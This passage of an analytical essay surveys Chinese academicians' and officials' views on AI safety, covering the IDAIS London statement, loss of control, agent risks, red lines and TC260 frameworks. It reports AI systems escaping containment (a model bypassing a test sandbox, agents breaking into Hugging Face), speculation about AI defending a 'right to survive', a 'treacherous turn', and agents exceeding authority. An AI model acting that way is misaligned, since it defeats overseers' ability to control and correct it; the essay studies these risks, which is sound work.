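The World AI Conference opened the day after the IDAIS meeting ended. Zheng Nanning, who had not signed the statement, gave a keynote at the conference's main forum. One slide covered safety and governance, but most of the speech was about a move from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI, meaning systems that understand goals, make plans and interact with other AI agents.

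Zheng argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned about competition. A company or country that deployed AI quickly might gain a temporary advantage, but the systems would probably be harder to explain and oversee.

Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. The official summary of that session mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges", but, as with Gao's lecture in 2018, the summary is not evidence of what the speaker himself said, whereas the July speech is. Concordia AI reported that the speech was the first time Zheng had spoken in public about frontier AI safety. It was only one slide in his keynote, but his concern about self-improvement was the same as the first of the Beijing red lines.

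### London: cyberattacks and biology

At the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the scientists turned to what people might do with AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names both Yao and Zhang as signatories.

The signatories predicted that within a year, terrorists, criminals and even individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and could do in hours coding work that took expert teams weeks. The signatories thought some damage was now likely, but urgent action could still keep it from spreading across a whole society.

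The signatories expected biology to follow more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025 these systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories feared that AI might soon help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature.

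These claims come close to two of the Beijing red lines, on cyberattacks and weapons. But the London signatories did not say that any system had crossed a line, and their statement does not use the term "red line". They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A legal agreement would make this binding. They also wanted developers to check the identity of people using the most dangerous capabilities, and governments to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

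Models that anyone can download were a special problem because developers cannot recall them after release. The signatories recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they expected this only to slow the spread of that knowledge. Many of the leading developers of downloadable models are in China, and Fu had defended such models in 2025. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems.

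The London statement lists loss of control near the end, among future risks. Yao and Zhang have continued to work on joint international reports, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which both co-authored. In July 2026, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) listed both on its steering committee, whose members took part as individuals, not as representatives of their institutions.

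## On what do the academicians agree and disagree?

Academicians who have spoken about AI safety generally want people to keep control of AI and countries to cooperate on its risks. They disagree about how close a loss of control is, what would cause it, and what to do about it, including whether development should ever wait for safety.

### Human control, cooperation and a common formula

Wu Hequan, a telecommunications engineer and CAE academician, put the shared view simply in an interview with the newspaper China Economic Times. In the English excerpts, China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that people should always keep control when they work with AI. Li Guojie, a computer architect and CAE academician, is far keener to see AI develop quickly. Even so, Li (2025), in *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*,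 called limits on the autonomy of AI agents a matter of human safety. (AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks with other software, where a chatbot only answers.)

Li doubted that control could be complete, writing that "autonomous" and "out of control" are almost synonyms. People want autonomous systems because they can adapt to complicated surroundings, but have to give up full control to get a truly autonomous one. Zhang Bo has often made a similar point. In remarks that Logogram quotes without a date, he said machines could not become intelligent if they completely obeyed people, and needed "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". So one academician who warns about AI and one who promotes it both expect to settle for less than full control.

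Gao Wen, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Bo have all called for international cooperation, but they mean different things by it. Zhang Bo hopes for common standards that serve all of humanity and allow for different views of ethics. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed proposals for audits and capability thresholds, which governments would have to enforce.

All these positions fit the official formula that China should coordinate "development and safety" (发展和安全). Anyone who uses it accepts that AI should advance and that people should manage its risks along the way. This excludes both a permanent ban on AI and an approach of developing first and regulating later. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who is not an academician, explicitly rejects the second approach.

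The formula does not specify which aim takes priority when the two conflict, or how much risk is acceptable. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, it also does not specify whether the danger is a runaway system or a foreign cyberattack. Zeng Yi, who is not an academician, praised the formula in an interview with People's Daily (2026), then said it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used similar language, but to argue that the industry could grow well only with a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel".

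### How near is loss of control?

Yao thinks AGI is arriving faster than expected, and Zheng Nanning argued in 2025 that AI was already starting to improve itself. If they are right, people have little time to work out how to control much more capable systems.

Li, writing in December 2024, expected AGI to take longer. He argued that it has no strict definition and will come gradually, not from a single invention. He also thought that training ever larger models on ever more data, the method behind recent progress, might be reaching its limit because high-quality text was running out and computing power was short. In his view, large models mostly imitated existing knowledge, whereas people can form and test new hypotheses when data are missing or contradictory.

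Some of these arguments have not held up well. The rapid gains in biology that the London signatories reported in April 2026 do not look like signs of a ceiling. Gradual progress is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people may not use the extra time to prepare.

A system also does not need to be an AGI to get around its controls. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two cases from the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. People could still stop the systems in both cases, but the cases support Yao's side more than Li's.

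CAICT's researchers came closer to Li's view in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, they ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. They rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because it would be extremely severe but was unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots, which are less severe but much more likely, ranked higher. The researchers still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

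This method makes sense for dividing this year's budget. It works less well for a danger that takes years to prepare for, because by the time the danger is likely, it may be too late to start preparing. CAICT and Yao's institute both belong to CnAISDA, so the association's members estimate the risk differently.

### Unreliable systems, misuse or superintelligence

Wu's worry begins with what models cannot do. Language models calculate the most probable output, he said, and lack real perception and understanding of the physical world. They therefore make things up and struggle with practical work in industry. Agents overcome part of this by learning from experience and consulting databases and other models, but Wu's interview lists new dangers that come with these abilities:

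- An agent cannot properly check what it has learned, so it may absorb false information and reason from it.
- Agents that work together may make conflicting decisions or compete for resources.
- An agent may exceed its authority. Blame would then be hard to assign, because the cause could lie in the model's training, the tools, the agent's memory or a vague instruction.
- A hacker who takes over an agent may gain access to the apps, databases and personal data it uses.

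Wu's argument is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on any forecast about AGI. It does not really depend on his low opinion of language models either, since an agent that understood the world better could still exceed its authority and might do more damage.

Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist and CAE academician, has also worked on the risks of existing systems. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote for CAE's journal, divides the risks of large language models into those that come from the model's complexity and those that come from its interaction with the outside world.

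Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin put misuse first in the London statement, which warned about cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. Zhang Bo has also taken misuse seriously, but Logogram reports that in 2022 he worried about deepfake fraud and dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons. That dismissal is hard to defend now, given the advances in biology that the London signatories described.

The academicians agree more about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than their priorities suggest. Zhang Bo has said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines need restrictions. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram thinks he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan strategically, rather than feelings.

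Fang wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). So Zhang Bo and Fang do not deny the danger that worries Yao, but they have spent more of their effort on systems that already exist.

### Engineering, domestic rules or red lines

Zhang Bo argues for engineering on the grounds that a law cannot make a fragile network reliable. He therefore proposed a third generation of AI, and in 2023 he advised building thorough evaluation and prediction into the design of autonomous systems. Fang and his co-authors offered a tool for assessing risks. They described real incidents on standard "risk label cards", which AI and human experts analysed together. They then graded each risk as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD,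 a software-security method that scores a threat by its damage, how many users it affects, and how easy it is to discover, exploit and repeat.

Wu relies more on rules about what an agent may do. An agent could answer simple questions freely but would face strict limits on anything that involved money or private data. It would log its decisions, tool use and memory changes so that investigators could trace a failure. Users would begin with simple, low-risk tasks and give an agent more authority as they came to trust it. They could also ask it to propose a plan and leave the decision to them.

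Companies could do most of this now, without first learning how to interpret a model. But extending trust step by step would not guard against a "treacherous turn", in which a machine obeys only while it is weak, as described in the 2021 paper that Gao co-wrote. Similarly, approving a plan protects people only if they understand it and it accurately describes what the machine will do.

Li went further than Wu by comparing autonomous AI with nuclear weapons and gene editing and calling for clear rules on which kinds nobody may build, backed by strong supervision. His proposal is close to a red line, although he did not name the forbidden technologies or say whether the rules should be national or international.

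Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin want international red lines because one country's rules cannot contain a model that people elsewhere can build or copy. Zheng's warning about competition supports their case, because a country that takes more care may fear falling behind. In a 2023 remark quoted by Wasil and Durgin, Zhang Ya-Qin compared technology to nuclear materials and said it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. The weakness of red lines is that rival governments must agree on them and be able to check each other.

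The three remedies are compatible, and Gao proposed both technical measures and international cooperation in 2024. The harder question is what developers should do when engineers cannot yet show that a system is safe.

### Should development slow?

Li answered that China must not let fear of losing control make it miss its chance to develop AI. He wanted scientists to be "rational promoters" of AI who neither stand by nor hold it back. His best argument is that delay would mean missing out on AI's benefits. AI had already predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and might help with other problems that people had failed to solve. He even saw promise in people's inability to explain large models, because two unexplained puzzles in physics at the start of the 20th century had led to relativity and quantum mechanics.

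Li would therefore let people use systems they cannot fully explain, as long as these pose no great danger, and learn as they go. His example was Chinese medicine, which people have used for thousands of years although it is hard to explain. The comparison works only for mistakes that people can notice and correct. Li excluded great dangers, but somebody has to identify them beforehand, which is difficult with a system nobody understands.

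The safety cases in the Venice statement, which Yao signed, put the burden of proof on developers instead. The London statement's pre-release delays would apply to particular models and would not slow the whole field.

Zhang Ya-Qin is also enthusiastic about AI development. In *人工智能发展的一些观点*, an outline from June 2024, he called AI the engine of a fourth industrial revolution. He wanted agents that plan their own tasks, write code and reach a high degree of self-improvement. Three months earlier, he had signed the Beijing red line against self-improvement without human approval. The two positions are consistent only if people approve the improvements, and his entry on agents does not mention approval.

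The more direct calls to slow down came from people who are not academicians. Zeng and Huang Tiejun both signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Logogram reports that in 2025 Huang argued for speeding up defences instead of slowing AI down.

### The official frameworks and Xi Jinping's speech

Official texts have also given more attention to control. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The second version, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first,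 whereas Li expects gradual progress. It also adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle.

The frameworks are not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the second as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. TC260 released the third on 14 September 2026, updating its risk classification and keeping the guiding principle of "safe and controllable" technology. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two expert bodies that took part, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre, and mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. It does not mention CAS, CAE or any academician.

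At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always be under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The national governance committee had used almost the same words in 2021. Unlike Li and Zhang Bo, Xi did not suggest that useful AI might require giving up some control. He also argued against foreign restrictions, opposing "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

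Analysts disagree about what Xi meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. She doubted that it showed concern about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, and thought the party might mean something broader, including the preservation of human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a real change of emphasis as Chinese models approached the frontier, but was unsure whether action would follow.

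Other officials have different priorities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI's dangers in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his top concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage. Cyberthreats came second, and he did not mention human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that Chinese policy ranked frontier safety below development and economic growth.

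The official wording may not come from academicians. TC260's fear of AI that copies itself and seeks power resembles the red lines that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. But TC260 had posted its security requirements for generative AI by 1 March, before that meeting. In a passage quoted by Wasil and Durgin, it told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

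Wu's interview raises the same problem. Two months after it appeared, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which users should keep the final decision over what agents do. The agencies may have been drafting these before he spoke, and human approval is a common precaution. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that many academic debates had limited influence on policy. The clearest echo is of China's top leader, Xi, who spoke in July of strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable. TC260 used this pair of phrases as its guiding principle in September.

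### Do public statements show what academicians believe?

Political limits make it uncertain what the academicians agree and disagree on. Logogram points out that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and that a prominent person may repeat an assigned message. Experts have more freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position, and what they choose to talk about there gives some indication of what they think. Gao co-signed a warning about AGI in 2021, and Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control. Both did so before TC260 published its first framework, so they were not repeating it. Wu spoke in 2026, when human control was already a standard official theme, so his detailed account of how agents fail is better evidence of his own views than his general conclusion.

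Some critics suspect that Chinese scientists talk about safety to mislead foreigners. Logogram finds this unlikely, because most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Only one of the three scientists it studied, Zhang Bo, is an academician, but the same argument applies to Li's article and Wu's interview. It applies much less to the IDAIS statements, which scientists wrote for governments around the world. Scientists may also be insincere with Chinese audiences, which include officials, funders and customers.

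Personal interests may lead academicians to emphasize AI's risks or to play them down. Zhang Bo's company sells protection for AI systems. Li works on computer architecture, and he argued in the same article that China must overcome its shortage of computing power, which would bring money to his field. Logogram adds that some experts may take up safety to join a global circle of far-sighted scientists, and thinks this is most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Statements are more convincing when they go against the speaker's interests, and Li had little to gain by admitting that autonomous AI cannot be fully controllable or by asking for a ban on some of it.

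Wasil and Durgin compared Chinese and American statements. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and senior academics who advise them. They used published English translations where these existed, and Durgin translated the rest. They followed a similar procedure for the United States.

A comparison of Chinese and American material found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, rapid self-improvement and systems that escape human control. The Chinese experts who spoke of existential risk were an influential minority. The Chinese material included rules against content that breaches "core Socialist values", while the American material had more on the role of the US AI Safety Institute.

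The study shows that such concerns exist in both countries, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so they would have left out a scientist who thought the fears overblown. They also described their search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Of the 12 Chinese quotations they print, seven come from two official documents. Of the other five, one is from Zeng and four are from academicians or, in the case of the 2021 AGI paper, from a team that included an academician.
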